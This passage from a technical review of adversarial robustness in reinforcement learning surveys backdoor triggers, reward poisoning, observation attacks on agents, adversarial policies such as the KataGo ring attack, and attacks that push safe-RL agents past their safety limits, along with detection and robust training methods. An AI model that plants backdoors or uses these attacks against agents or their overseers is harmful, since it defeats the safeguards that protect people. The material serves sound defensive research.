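2. The agent's observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them.

A learning algorithm's performance has two measures, the probability of a catastrophic failure and the total reward if no catastrophe occurs. Both are needed because a robot that never leaves its charger may cause no catastrophes but earn no reward. A single catastrophe in the real environment counts as immediate failure. In a second version of the model, the agent first trains on a batch of episodes, and only catastrophes after training count.

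Christiano assumed that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. The agent aims to earn as much as the best policy, within some class, that never makes a catastrophic decision. He also assumed an oracle that can competently judge whether behavior is catastrophic. A person can judge a weak system, but a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look harmless. For powerful systems, he wanted the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent and has an adequate way of overseeing it. How to oversee such an agent adequately is itself an unsolved problem.

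When Christiano reposted the essay in 2019, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that the assumption about safe policies is somewhat strong. The assumption fails if the environment can do anything a computer could simulate and the oracle evaluates only outcomes. For example, if the oracle classifies a camera image of an injured worker as a catastrophe, some environment produces that image whatever the robot does, so no policy is safe there and the problem has no solution. Shah thought this could be avoided by either limiting what the environment can do or having the oracle evaluate the agent's actions as well as the outcome.

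A commenter, rmoehn, replied that Christiano had already chosen to judge decisions, since the oracle sees actions and the first condition concerns the agent's decision. Shah answered that this makes the goal more modest, because the agent learns to avoid catastrophes it could have foreseen, which is closer to robust corrigibility than to preventing every catastrophe. The larger goal, rmoehn thought, would lead the agent to spend much of its effort predicting and preventing disasters instead of doing its job. The two agreed that the essay should have said that the oracle must be able to tell when an agent is accountable.

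Judging decisions makes the problem solvable, but it can miss harm caused by tampering with the agent's sensor data. Suppose an attacker feeds the robot footage of an empty aisle and it drives into a worker. The transcript shows an empty aisle, so the oracle may judge the decision reasonable even though the worker is hurt. To protect the worker, the designer also needs Shah's other remedy, a limit on what the adversary can do. Under a threat model where attackers can falsify the camera but not the bumper sensor, people can expect the robot to check one against the other, and the oracle can judge its behavior unacceptable if it doesn't.

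### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a policy, usually by tampering with its training. The agent behaves normally until a trigger appears, then switches to behaviour the attacker chose. The trigger may be a small patch in the corner of a game's screen or a sequence of moves by an opponent. NIST notes that the attacker must control data both in training, to plant the rule, and after deployment, to trigger it. The attacker may still need only limited access. *TooBadRL* (2025), for example, assumes an attacker who knows the environment well and can influence part of the training, but does not know the final network or the details of the training algorithm.

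Random testing has almost no chance of finding such a trigger, because a patch of nine pixels with 256 shades each has about 5 × 10²¹ possible patterns. Oversight during training, which Christiano hopes might reveal malign behaviour, doesn't help either if the attacker ran the training.

In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) try to detect the backdoor as it activates. The defender cannot look inside the agent but can run it in a clean environment. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, to 20,000 recorded episodes. The uncertainty rises when the deployed agent departs from its recorded behaviour. The model needs whole episodes, so at each step the defence completes the current episode with the endings of recorded ones and averages the results.

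Across seven games, a step with an active backdoor got a higher uncertainty score than a normal step about 86 percent of the time. Guo and Huang also tested backdoors in which a simple if-statement switches the agent to a separate malicious policy. The score detected these slightly better, while several rival defences did no better than chance. When Guo and Huang tried to design backdoor actions that the detector would score as normal, the backdoor either failed to work or harmed the agent's ordinary play and raised the uncertainty score again.

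These results are good for a detector that uses only behaviour, but they would be hard to act on. Against a recent attack in the game Pong, the defence caught 75 percent of backdoor steps but wrongly flagged 10 percent of normal ones, or about 20 false alarms in a clean episode of 200 steps. The method also detects any unfamiliar behaviour, so it needs a clean environment that resembles the real one.

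### When false rewards are cheap

An attacker who controls the rewards can try to teach the agent a chosen *target policy*. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) determines when the attacker can do this efficiently in linear Markov decision processes. In these processes, a list of numbers φ(s, a), called features, describes each state s and action a. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a) · θ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. The attacker sees everything. An attack is efficient if, over T episodes, the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T and the agent follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes.

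The test is an optimization problem. It looks for false weights θ† that make the gap ε as large as possible, subject to these conditions in every state the target policy visits:

Q†(s, target action) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε, for every other action a

φ(s, target action) · θ† = φ(s, target action) · θ

Here Q† is the Q-function under the false rewards, and a further condition limits the size of the weights. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved that an attack that changes the rewards only a little in total exists if and only if the largest possible ε is above zero. Under the second condition, the attacker leaves the reward for target actions unchanged. When the gap ε is positive, any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero will take non-target actions less and less often, so the attacker will need to change rewards less and less often.

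Suppose a robot can drive at a slow, medium or fast speed, and its reward is a straight-line function of speed. An attacker who wants it to drive fast can leave the reward for fast driving unchanged and tilt the line so that the slower speeds earn less. This doesn't work for an attacker who wants medium speed, because the middle of a straight line is never higher than both ends. The largest gap is therefore zero, and to force medium speed the attacker would have to change the rewards by a total amount that grows in proportion to T. The features protect the robot from this attack even if its learning algorithm has no defences.

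An attacker who has to estimate the environment can still succeed under further conditions, but the attack cost grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, the attack cost would be about 32 times as high.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues evaluated their test on three simulated control tasks, using linear approximations learned by a network. The attack achieved its goal in 97 to 100 percent of cases where the test predicted success, and failed in 88 to 93 percent of cases where it predicted failure. The same task could get either result, depending on which approximation the network had learned, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the original nonlinear task. A result of "robust" also covers only one target policy, so a designer would have to repeat the test for every policy an attacker might want.

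## Attacking a trained agent to find its failures

Once the threat model is written, the tester looks for the most damaging thing the adversary could do. Random trials rarely find it, so testers play the adversary themselves. An attack that makes the agent fail proves that the agent has a weakness. If no attack succeeds, either the agent is robust or the attacks were weak, so the reliability of the test depends on how strong the attacks are.

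### Changing the agent's observations

An attacker with a copy of a policy network can calculate how each pixel of an image affects the agent's preference for its chosen action. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used this to attack agents that had learned four Atari games by model-free methods. They borrowed the *fast gradient sign method* from research on image classifiers. It defines a loss L that grows as the network becomes less likely to choose its preferred action, then shifts every pixel of the observation o by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

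õ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ L)

A Q-network produces scores instead of probabilities, so the attack first converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax function, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are many of them. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers. If each has the same influence on the loss, shifting them all in the harmful direction has 12,288 times the effect of shifting one. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the total effect is typically about √12,288, or 111, times that of shifting one.

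In many cases, an ε of 0.001 cut the agent's return by half or more. All three training methods that Huang and colleagues tested produced vulnerable agents, and deep Q-learning produced the most vulnerable. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image. Saving the altered image in that format would round away the change, so the attacker would need access to the pixel values inside the agent's software, or a larger ε.

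*Projected gradient descent* is a stronger version of the same attack. It takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each and returning to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. Both versions usually target only the agent's next action. The largest change to a warehouse robot's next movement might be a harmless swerve in an open aisle. An attacker who plans ahead could use smaller changes to steer the robot gradually towards the edge of a loading dock.

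### The attacker's own decision process

Planning ahead to maximize a total is what reinforcement learning does, and an attacker can use it too. As long as the victim's policy π stays fixed, the victim is simply part of the attacker's environment. In each state s, the attacker chooses a false observation s̃ within the permitted range. The victim responds with an action, and the environment moves to a new state s′. For the attacker, this is a Markov decision process with s̃ as the action:

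P_attack(s′ | s, s̃) = Σₐ π(a | s̃) · P(s′ | s, a)

r_attack(s, s̃) = −Σₐ π(a | s̃) · r(s, a)

The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's reward. An optimal attacker would reduce the victim's return to its worst case under this threat model. The attacker does not need to know the transition rule P, since it can learn from experience with the same model-free methods that trained the victim.

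*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tests agents with three kinds of learned attacker. SA-RL chooses the false observation directly, which is slow to learn when observations contain thousands of numbers. PA-AD instead chooses an action for the victim to take, then uses gradients to find a false observation that produces it. A robot has far fewer joints than its camera has pixels, so PA-AD has much less to learn. Robust SARSA learns a Q-function for the victim and looks for observations that lead to low-value actions.

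In practice, a learned attacker is weaker than the optimal one, so the victim's return against it is only an upper bound on the worst-case return. Lower bounds require certificates.

### Making an agent break its safety limits

An attacker may want something other than a low score. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on agents that had learned to maximize reward while keeping their expected safety cost below a limit κ. One attacker chose false observations that led to actions with a high expected cost, and the other chose ones that led to actions with a high expected reward.

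Liu and colleagues explain why the second attacker is dangerous even though it seems to help the agent. If an agent has found the best policy that respects the limit, any policy that earns more reward must break the limit. They call such policies *tempting*. An attacker who raises this agent's reward above its normal level has therefore pushed it over the limit. Liu and colleagues also prove that, if the class of policies is slightly enlarged, the optimal policy's expected cost equals κ exactly, which leaves no safety margin against an attack.

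In one task, a simulated car earned reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurred a cost for speeding or crossing them. Without an attack, it averaged a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16 per episode. Under the maximum-reward attack, with ε at 0.05, the reward rose to 625 and the cost to 184. The maximum-cost attack gave almost identical figures. Judged by reward alone, the car appeared to improve under attack, unlike Fan and colleagues' speeding car, which lost a little of its score.

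By comparison, a standard attack that tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible lowered the reward but caused few violations, probably because an agent that performs badly often stays away from the dangerous states. A tester who used only this attack would have concluded that the agents were fairly safe.

The maximum-reward attack raised the reward in four of the six tasks, but it did not always stay hidden. When the car had to drive in a circle without leaving a safe area, the attack raised the cost from 1.3 to 89 but lowered the reward from 447 to 296. Both attackers choose each false observation using a Q-function for the undisturbed agent, so they can misjudge the effect of a long series of changes.

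### Opponents that win by confusing the victim

Many attackers cannot alter a victim's observations directly. A pedestrian, for example, cannot edit a car's camera image but can change what it shows by choosing where to stand. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied such attackers in two-player games between simulated robots. They fixed the victim's policy and used model-free reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat it. The attacker could play against the victim without limit but had no access to its network. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Each attacker trained for 20 million, less than 3 percent as many.

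In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of the time, while the attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86 percent of the time. It never stood up, but lay contorted on the ground.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. The runner then beat the attacker 99 percent of the time, although it did worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 percent. The attacker had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, as blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 percent of games.

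The attack worked less well when the attacker had less freedom. In a sumo game, a robot loses if it falls over, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games, but the attacker won only 62 and 45 percent of games against two others, fewer than ordinary opponents won. Sumo victims with four-legged bodies were also harder to exploit, because these bodies have fewer joints for an attacker to display in odd positions.

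Gleave and colleagues trained a victim further against its attacker, and the victim learned to beat that attacker. When they ran the attack again, they found a new attacker that beat the retrained victim by physically interfering with it. The retraining may therefore have removed one type of weakness and left another.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

These victims were not especially good at their games, and a stronger agent might have fewer weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

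KataGo is not purely model-free because it chooses moves by searching possible continuations with the rules of Go, which are a perfect model of the game. Its neural network guides this search by suggesting moves and estimating the chance of winning. With the search turned off, KataGo chooses moves directly from the network and still plays about as well as a top-100 European player. The results without search are therefore the closest to the model-free case, though the network learned by imitating the search's output.

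The attacker could obtain the output of KataGo's network for any position but could not see its weights. It searched ahead, using the network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

In Go, two passes in a row end the game. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could not pass until passing was safe, and trained a new attacker against the repaired program.

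The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring before KataGo responds to the danger. It won all 1,048 games when the repaired KataGo played without search. It won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 *visits*, or steps of search, per move. KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. The attacker won 97 percent of games at the same setting against KataGo without the passing repair. KataGo still lost 72 percent of games with ten million visits per move.

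The attacker loses to amateur Go players and beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific mistake that KataGo makes. Human experts have learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. An agent's skill in ordinary play is therefore a poor guide to its worst-case performance, even in a game where every training partner was trying to win.

### Three repairs that failed

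Go players can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, so a program as strong as KataGo should be able to as well. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses by training new attackers against each one.

KataGo's developers had tried the first repair by starting a small share of its training games from positions that showed the ring attack. The resulting network never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the new network, using only 8 percent as much computation as the defence, and its win rate rose to 92 percent. They also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and later cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions.

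For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. With a modest amount of search, each version of KataGo won more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker from its training, but new attackers still beat the final version.

| Repair | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
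|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

The separately trained attacker used less than 5 percent as much computation as the program it beat. It started from an early version of the attacker that did not yet use rings, but still discovered a ring attack.

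The third repair changed the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make large rings hard to recognize. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat this program too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

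The second repair protected KataGo least when it searched very little. At the lowest search settings, KataGo remained vulnerable throughout the nine rounds, even to attackers it had trained against. Much of the improvement at higher settings may therefore depend on search, which a purely model-free agent would not have.

### Agents with explicit world models

An agent with an explicit world model could in principle detect when an image contradicts its predictions. Three papers from 2026 describe attacks on such agents, mainly from the Dreamer family. A Dreamer agent converts each image into an internal state, remembers that state from step to step, and learns to predict how it will change. It trains its policy on imagined sequences of these states.

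*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan et al., 2026) tested attacks with five different goals on four Dreamer agents across 20 simulated tasks. Three of the goals would also work against many model-free agents: changing the agent's actions, making its actions more random, and lowering the return it predicts. The other two exploit the world model by pushing its internal state away from the normal value, or by making the image disagree with the model's prediction. Of the 80 combinations of agent and task, lowering the predicted return did the most damage in 32 and making actions more random did the most in 28. The two goals specific to world models did the most damage in only 4 each.

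All five attacks did much more damage than random noise. On one set of ten tasks, the most robust agent kept an average of 82 percent of the maximum score under random noise and between 35 and 42 percent under the attacks. Its world model did not protect it, but attackers gained little by targeting that model.

The agent's memory partly protects it, because it acts on what it remembers as well as on the current image. Zhang and colleagues found that altering every second image did substantial damage, while altering every fourth did little. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that persists from one image to the next. They collected 600 alterations that lowered the agent's predicted return and extracted the 32 patterns that best summarized them. During the attack, they combined only these patterns and changed the mixture gradually. This lowered a simulated walker's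 reward by 26 percent, compared with 13 percent for an attack that optimized every pixel separately for each image. In Pong, it lowered the agent's score from 21 to 3.

Zhang and colleagues also found that attacking the first half of an episode did more damage than attacking the second half. They attribute this to false information lingering in the agent's memory. That may be part of the explanation, but a robot that loses its balance early also has to recover physically, even if the agent has no memory.

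*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of attack. It starts with settings that worked on similar tasks, tries them in short runs, and uses the results to propose better ones. Across 26 Atari games, its attacks caused an average normalized reward loss of 1.03, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen settings and 0.50 for another automated method. One type of attack was most often the best on Atari, and a different type was on simulated robots. The system could also choose the size of the alterations, so some of the improvement may come from larger alterations rather than better attacks. A tester who has already fixed ε in the threat model should keep it fixed during the search.

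None of these experiments tested a model-free agent against the same attacks, so they do not show whether an explicit world model makes an agent more or less robust overall.

### How a test can overstate robustness

Developers usually test image classifiers on images not used in training. Reinforcement learning agents, however, are typically trained and tested in the same environment, according to MIT Technology Review. Gleave told the magazine that "we're not really evaluating policies in a comprehensive enough fashion." Adding an adversary to the test helps only if the adversary is strong enough.

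The settings that make a learned attacker strong against one agent, such as its learning rate and how much it explores, may be weak against another. Andam and colleagues, who also introduce a training method called Advis, ran 432 configurations of the PA-AD attacker against six agents, each trained with a different defence. The most damaging 5 percent of configurations overlapped little between agents. Reusing settings tuned against one agent can therefore make another look more robust than it is.

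Trying a few settings at random is not much more reliable. If 1 percent of settings produce a strong attack on a particular agent, a tester who tries 30 has a 26 percent chance of finding one, and would need to try about 300 for a 95 percent chance. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

Using several kinds of attacker also matters, because an agent that looks robust against one kind can do badly against another. One agent that controlled a simulated walking robot scored about 5,800 without an attack. The strongest Robust SARSA attacker reduced its score to 1,600, although none of the 600 SA-RL attackers had brought it below 4,700.

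Averaging over attackers can hide an agent's worst failures. Andam and colleagues compared five agents across the 432 PA-AD attackers. An agent that failed badly against a few attackers ranked first by both mean and median return, ahead of one that never did. They recommend reporting the lowest return or the average over the worst few percent of attackers, though the cutoff can change the ranking. In the walking task, one agent ranked first when they averaged over the worst 2 percent or less, and another did when they included more.

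An attack must also account for the agent's defences. Zhang and colleagues passed images through filters, such as JPEG compression, before the agent received them. This undid part of the damage when the attacker did not know about the filter, but much less when the attacker optimized its changes to work despite it. Filtering helped little on a pole-balancing task, perhaps because it blurred the thin pole.

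Attacks sometimes transfer between agents, even though the best settings do not. The ring strategy worked on several Go programs. On one robot-arm task, Zhang and colleagues found that images altered to fool one Dreamer agent also did serious damage to the other three. An attacker may therefore not need access to the victim. An agent that resists a transferred attack may still fail against an attacker trained on it.

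### A procedure for testing

Testers can begin with checks that take little effort. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source tool that searches for starting conditions in which an agent fails. The tool can also check whether the agent's behaviour changes sensibly with the environment, for example whether a spacecraft uses more thrust to land when gravity is stronger. These checks catch ordinary faults, but testers still need to test an agent that passes them against attackers trained to beat it.

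The tester should use several kinds of attacker, with many settings for each, and tune them to the agent with all its defences switched on. Some attackers should aim to lower the reward and others to raise each safety cost. The tester should then rerun the strongest attackers on new episodes, because the worst of thousands of noisy results is partly due to chance.

After every repair, the tester has to train new attackers against the repaired agent, not just replay the old ones. Repaired versions of KataGo beat their old attackers but lost to new ones. Some of the new attackers should continue training from the latest old ones, which takes little compute. Others should start from a much earlier version of the attacker that has not yet settled on a strategy, which is how Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack.

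These tests take a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues needed about 8,300 processor-hours per environment to evaluate six training methods on small simulated robots. A test report should therefore state how much computation the attackers used, as Tseng and colleagues do. If no attacker succeeds, the tester can say that breaking the agent under this threat model probably takes more computation than the test used, but not that it is impossible.

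## Training against disturbed observations and actions

An obvious way to help an agent withstand attacks is to attack it during training, so that it learns to cope. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried this on a simulated humanoid robot. After ordinary training, the robot scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. After training in which an attacker disturbed half of the steps, it scored 234 without an attack and 98 under attack.

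In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) note that training under attack can fail because reinforcement learning needs episodes that earn some reward, and an agent disabled by an attacker may earn none. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the problem needed its own theory.

### A decision process with false observations

They defined the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, which adds to an ordinary decision process a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show in each state s. As in the attacks already described, the agent acts on the false observation ŝ while the environment responds to the true state. The worst-case value of a policy π satisfies

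V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · ( r(s, a) + γ · E( V(s′) ) )

For a fixed policy, anyone who knows the transition rule can solve this by repeated calculation, as with Bellman's equation. Finding the best policy is harder, and a small example from Zhang and colleagues shows why.

The example has three states arranged in a circle, and the agent can either stay or move on to the next one. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so no policy can earn more than 100. The attacker can make any state look like any other to the agent.

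| Policy | Worst-case return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row earns 100 from every state when nobody interferes. Under attack it earns nothing, because the attacker can always show it a state that makes it choose the wrong action. The coin toss doesn't depend on the observed state, so the attacker can't affect it. An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one, but here no deterministic policy matches the coin toss from every state.

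No policy of this kind is best from every state. To be best everywhere, a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, so the agent would have to stay whenever it observed either one. It would also have to stay when it observed state 1, since the attacker can show it state 1 when it is really in state 2 or 3. But always staying earns nothing from state 1, so a designer must decide which starting states matter most. One compromise is to stay 90 percent of the time regardless of the observation, which earns about 61, 66 and 63 from states 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

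These policies are all *stationary*, meaning they use only the current observation and never change. Memory can help. If the agent could see its rewards, it could stay once and, if that earned nothing, move once and then stay for good. This would earn 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other two. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) gives the first algorithm for computing approximate equilibria when the agent can use its past observations. In such an equilibrium, neither the agent nor the attacker can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own strategy.

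### How much an attacker can take away

The coin toss loses nothing under attack because false observations don't change its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues generalized this into a theorem. It measures the change in behaviour by the *total variation distance* D, which is half the sum of the changes in the action probabilities. If a false observation lowers a robot's chance of braking from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises its chance of driving on from 0.1 to 0.2, the distance is 0.1. The theorem bounds the value lost in any state:

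value lost ≤ α · max over s and ŝ of D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) )

α = 2 · ( 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ) · max |r|

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 2 × 9,901 = 19,802. For the braking robot, the theorem limits the loss in return from an attack to 1,980, but the robot's return can never exceed 100. The bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.005, that is, when no permitted disturbance shifts the action probabilities by more than half a percentage point.

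Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original derivation of the constant left out a division by 1 − γ in one term. The corrected constant is 2 · max |r| / (1 − γ)², or 20,000 in this case. They also replaced the largest distance over all states with the average over the states the agent visits.

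The constant is large because a single mistake can reduce all later rewards. Suppose an attack adds a 0.5 percent chance per step of an irreversible mistake, after which the agent earns nothing. Its return falls from 100 to about 67. The bound allows a loss of 100, about three times the actual loss. A designer can use the theorem to decide what to train for, but a useful guarantee usually requires analysing a particular trained policy.

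### Penalizing changes in action

The theorem suggests training the agent to act almost the same way on every observation the attacker could show. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for this to the ordinary training loss. Many robot policies output an average action μ(s) and add random noise with variance σ². For these, the penalty in state s is

max over ŝ in B(s) of |μ(ŝ) − μ(s)|² / (2σ²)

A weight κ scales the penalty. For a Q-network, the penalty depends on whether a permitted disturbance could make another action score higher than the agent's preferred one.

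Computing the penalty requires finding the worst disturbance for each state in a training batch. A gradient search can do this, with random noise added because the gradient is zero at the true observation. Another method, *convex relaxation*, calculates a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for the permitted inputs. The range may be wider than necessary, but calculating it takes only a constant factor more computation than running the network.

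Trained with the penalty, the humanoid robot scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest attack. In Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 reduced an ordinary agent's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, while an agent trained with the penalty still scored 21.

The humanoid improved even without an attacker, but other agents lost ordinary performance in exchange for robustness. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that in HalfCheetah, a running task, an ordinary agent scored 7,117 without an attack and −660 under the strongest one. The penalized agent scored about half as much without an attack, 3,632, but still scored 3,028 under the strongest one. Raising κ too far also harms performance. At the highest setting tested, a hopping robot scored 1,436 without an attack, compared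 with 3,705 at a lower setting. An agent can always avoid the penalty completely by ignoring its observations, as in the coin toss example.

Designers usually choose the weight by trying several values. In *A Unified and Constrained View*, Andam and colleagues instead adjust it during training. The designer sets a target for the worst-case return. The weight increases while the agent's estimated worst-case return is below the target and decreases once the agent meets it.

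Coding errors can weaken the penalty without anyone noticing. In their paper on Advis, described below, Andam and colleagues report that the original gradient search scaled its random noise incorrectly. Early in training the noise was almost zero, so the search could hardly leave its starting point, where the gradient is zero. Most later projects built on this code and inherited the error.

The penalty also doesn't account for where an action leads. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. The policies that follow these routes may change their actions equally little under attack, but a small change that is harmless on the other route is fatal near the bomb, so a robust agent has to choose the safer route.

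### Training with a learned attacker

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that this weakness doesn't come from neural networks. They gave an agent a table of the best action for every square of a small grid with a target and several traps. The attacker could only show the agent a neighbouring square in place of its own, but this repeatedly led the agent into a trap. Using planning software, the researchers then found a policy for the same grid that keeps a partial record of past observations, which avoided almost all of the damage.

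*Alternating training with learned adversaries*, or ATLA, is a method for training agents that choose safer routes. The attacker starts as an untrained network. While it stays fixed, the agent acts on the attacker's false observations and updates its policy from the rewards it earns. The agent then stays fixed while the attacker trains to lower the agent's return. The two take turns until training ends. Earlier adversarial training used weaker attackers, which mostly followed the gradient of a value network.

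They also gave some agents an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. In HalfCheetah, the worst returns under attack were:

| Training | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 5,609 | −886 |
| Alternating | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| Alternating, with memory | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| Alternating, with memory and penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 |

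Memory did not help agents trained without an attacker. Combining memory, the penalty and alternating training with an attacker worked best in all four tasks tested. In one task, a four-legged robot under attack scored 33 with alternating training alone, 716 with memory added, and 3,765 with both memory and the penalty. The penalty alone scored 2,511, so training against an attacker does not always help the most.

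The main drawback is that the attacker needs its own episodes to learn from, which roughly doubles the computation. The attacker's task can also be harder than the agent's. A variant called PA-ATLA makes that task easier by using the PA-AD attacker described earlier, which has less to learn.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Liang and colleagues avoid training an attacker by asking which actions one could cause. Their method, WocaR, uses convex relaxation to find the set A(s′) of actions that the policy might take in state s′ under some permitted disturbance. It then trains an additional Q-network, the *worst-attack critic*, to satisfy

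Q_worst(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E( min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′) )

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent's preferred next action is worth 10. An attacker using permitted disturbances could trick the agent into taking an action worth 4, but not one worth 0. The ordinary estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the worst-attack estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The agent favours actions that score high on both estimates, which steers it away from the bomb.

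Liang and colleagues proved that the exact solution of this equation is the policy's value against the strongest attacker. Convex relaxation may include actions that the attacker cannot cause, which makes the solution a lower bound on that value. In practice, a network learns the values from samples, so its estimates can be too high or too low.

WocaR learns from the episodes that ordinary training already collects. In a walking task, Liang and colleagues report 20 percent more reward than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with about half as many samples and half the running time. The published method also includes a smoothness penalty that gives more weight to states where a bad action would do more harm. Andam and colleagues found that the code left out this weighting. It also calculated the reachable actions for a disturbance of 0.01 in every task, although the usual attack budgets in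 these tasks are 0.05 to 0.15.

### Reweighting recorded episodes

Advis, which Andam and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs neither an attacker nor an additional network. It takes the episodes the agent has just recorded and asks how likely each would have been under attack. For every action that turned out better than average, convex relaxation gives the lowest probability to which an attacker could push it. For every action that turned out worse, it gives the highest. An episode's weight is the product over its steps of

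(worst-case probability of the action) / (original probability of the action)

Suppose the agent records two ten-step episodes. The first earned 100, and an attacker could lower the probability of each action in it from 0.5 to 0.4, so its weight is (0.4/0.5)¹⁰, or about 0.11. The second earned 20, and an attacker could raise the probability of each action in it from 0.5 to 0.6, so its weight is (0.6/0.5)¹⁰, or about 6.2. The plain average return is 60, but the weighted average, which estimates the return under attack, is about 21. Advis adds a term to the training loss that either rewards a high estimate or penalizes the gap between the estimate and the ordinary return. Which version works best depends on the task.

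Multiplying so many ratios makes the weights unstable. Over a hundred steps, the two weights in this example would differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. Dividing by the number of episodes instead of the total weight would give an estimate of 67, which is higher than the plain average even though the attacker can only do harm. Andam and colleagues therefore divide by the total weight, use short stretches of each episode, and raise the attack budget gradually during training. The estimate is still approximate, because there may be no single false observation that produces all of the worst-case probabilities at once.

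Advis uses the formula for these probabilities from Radial, a 2021 method that applies the ordinary training loss to them one step at a time. Andam and colleagues compared the methods on a hopping robot, a walking robot and HalfCheetah, using the thousands of attackers described in the previous section. Each cell shows the return without an attack and then the return under the strongest attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Training time, relative to ordinary training |
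|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 1.9 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 2.0 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 3.9 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 2.1 |
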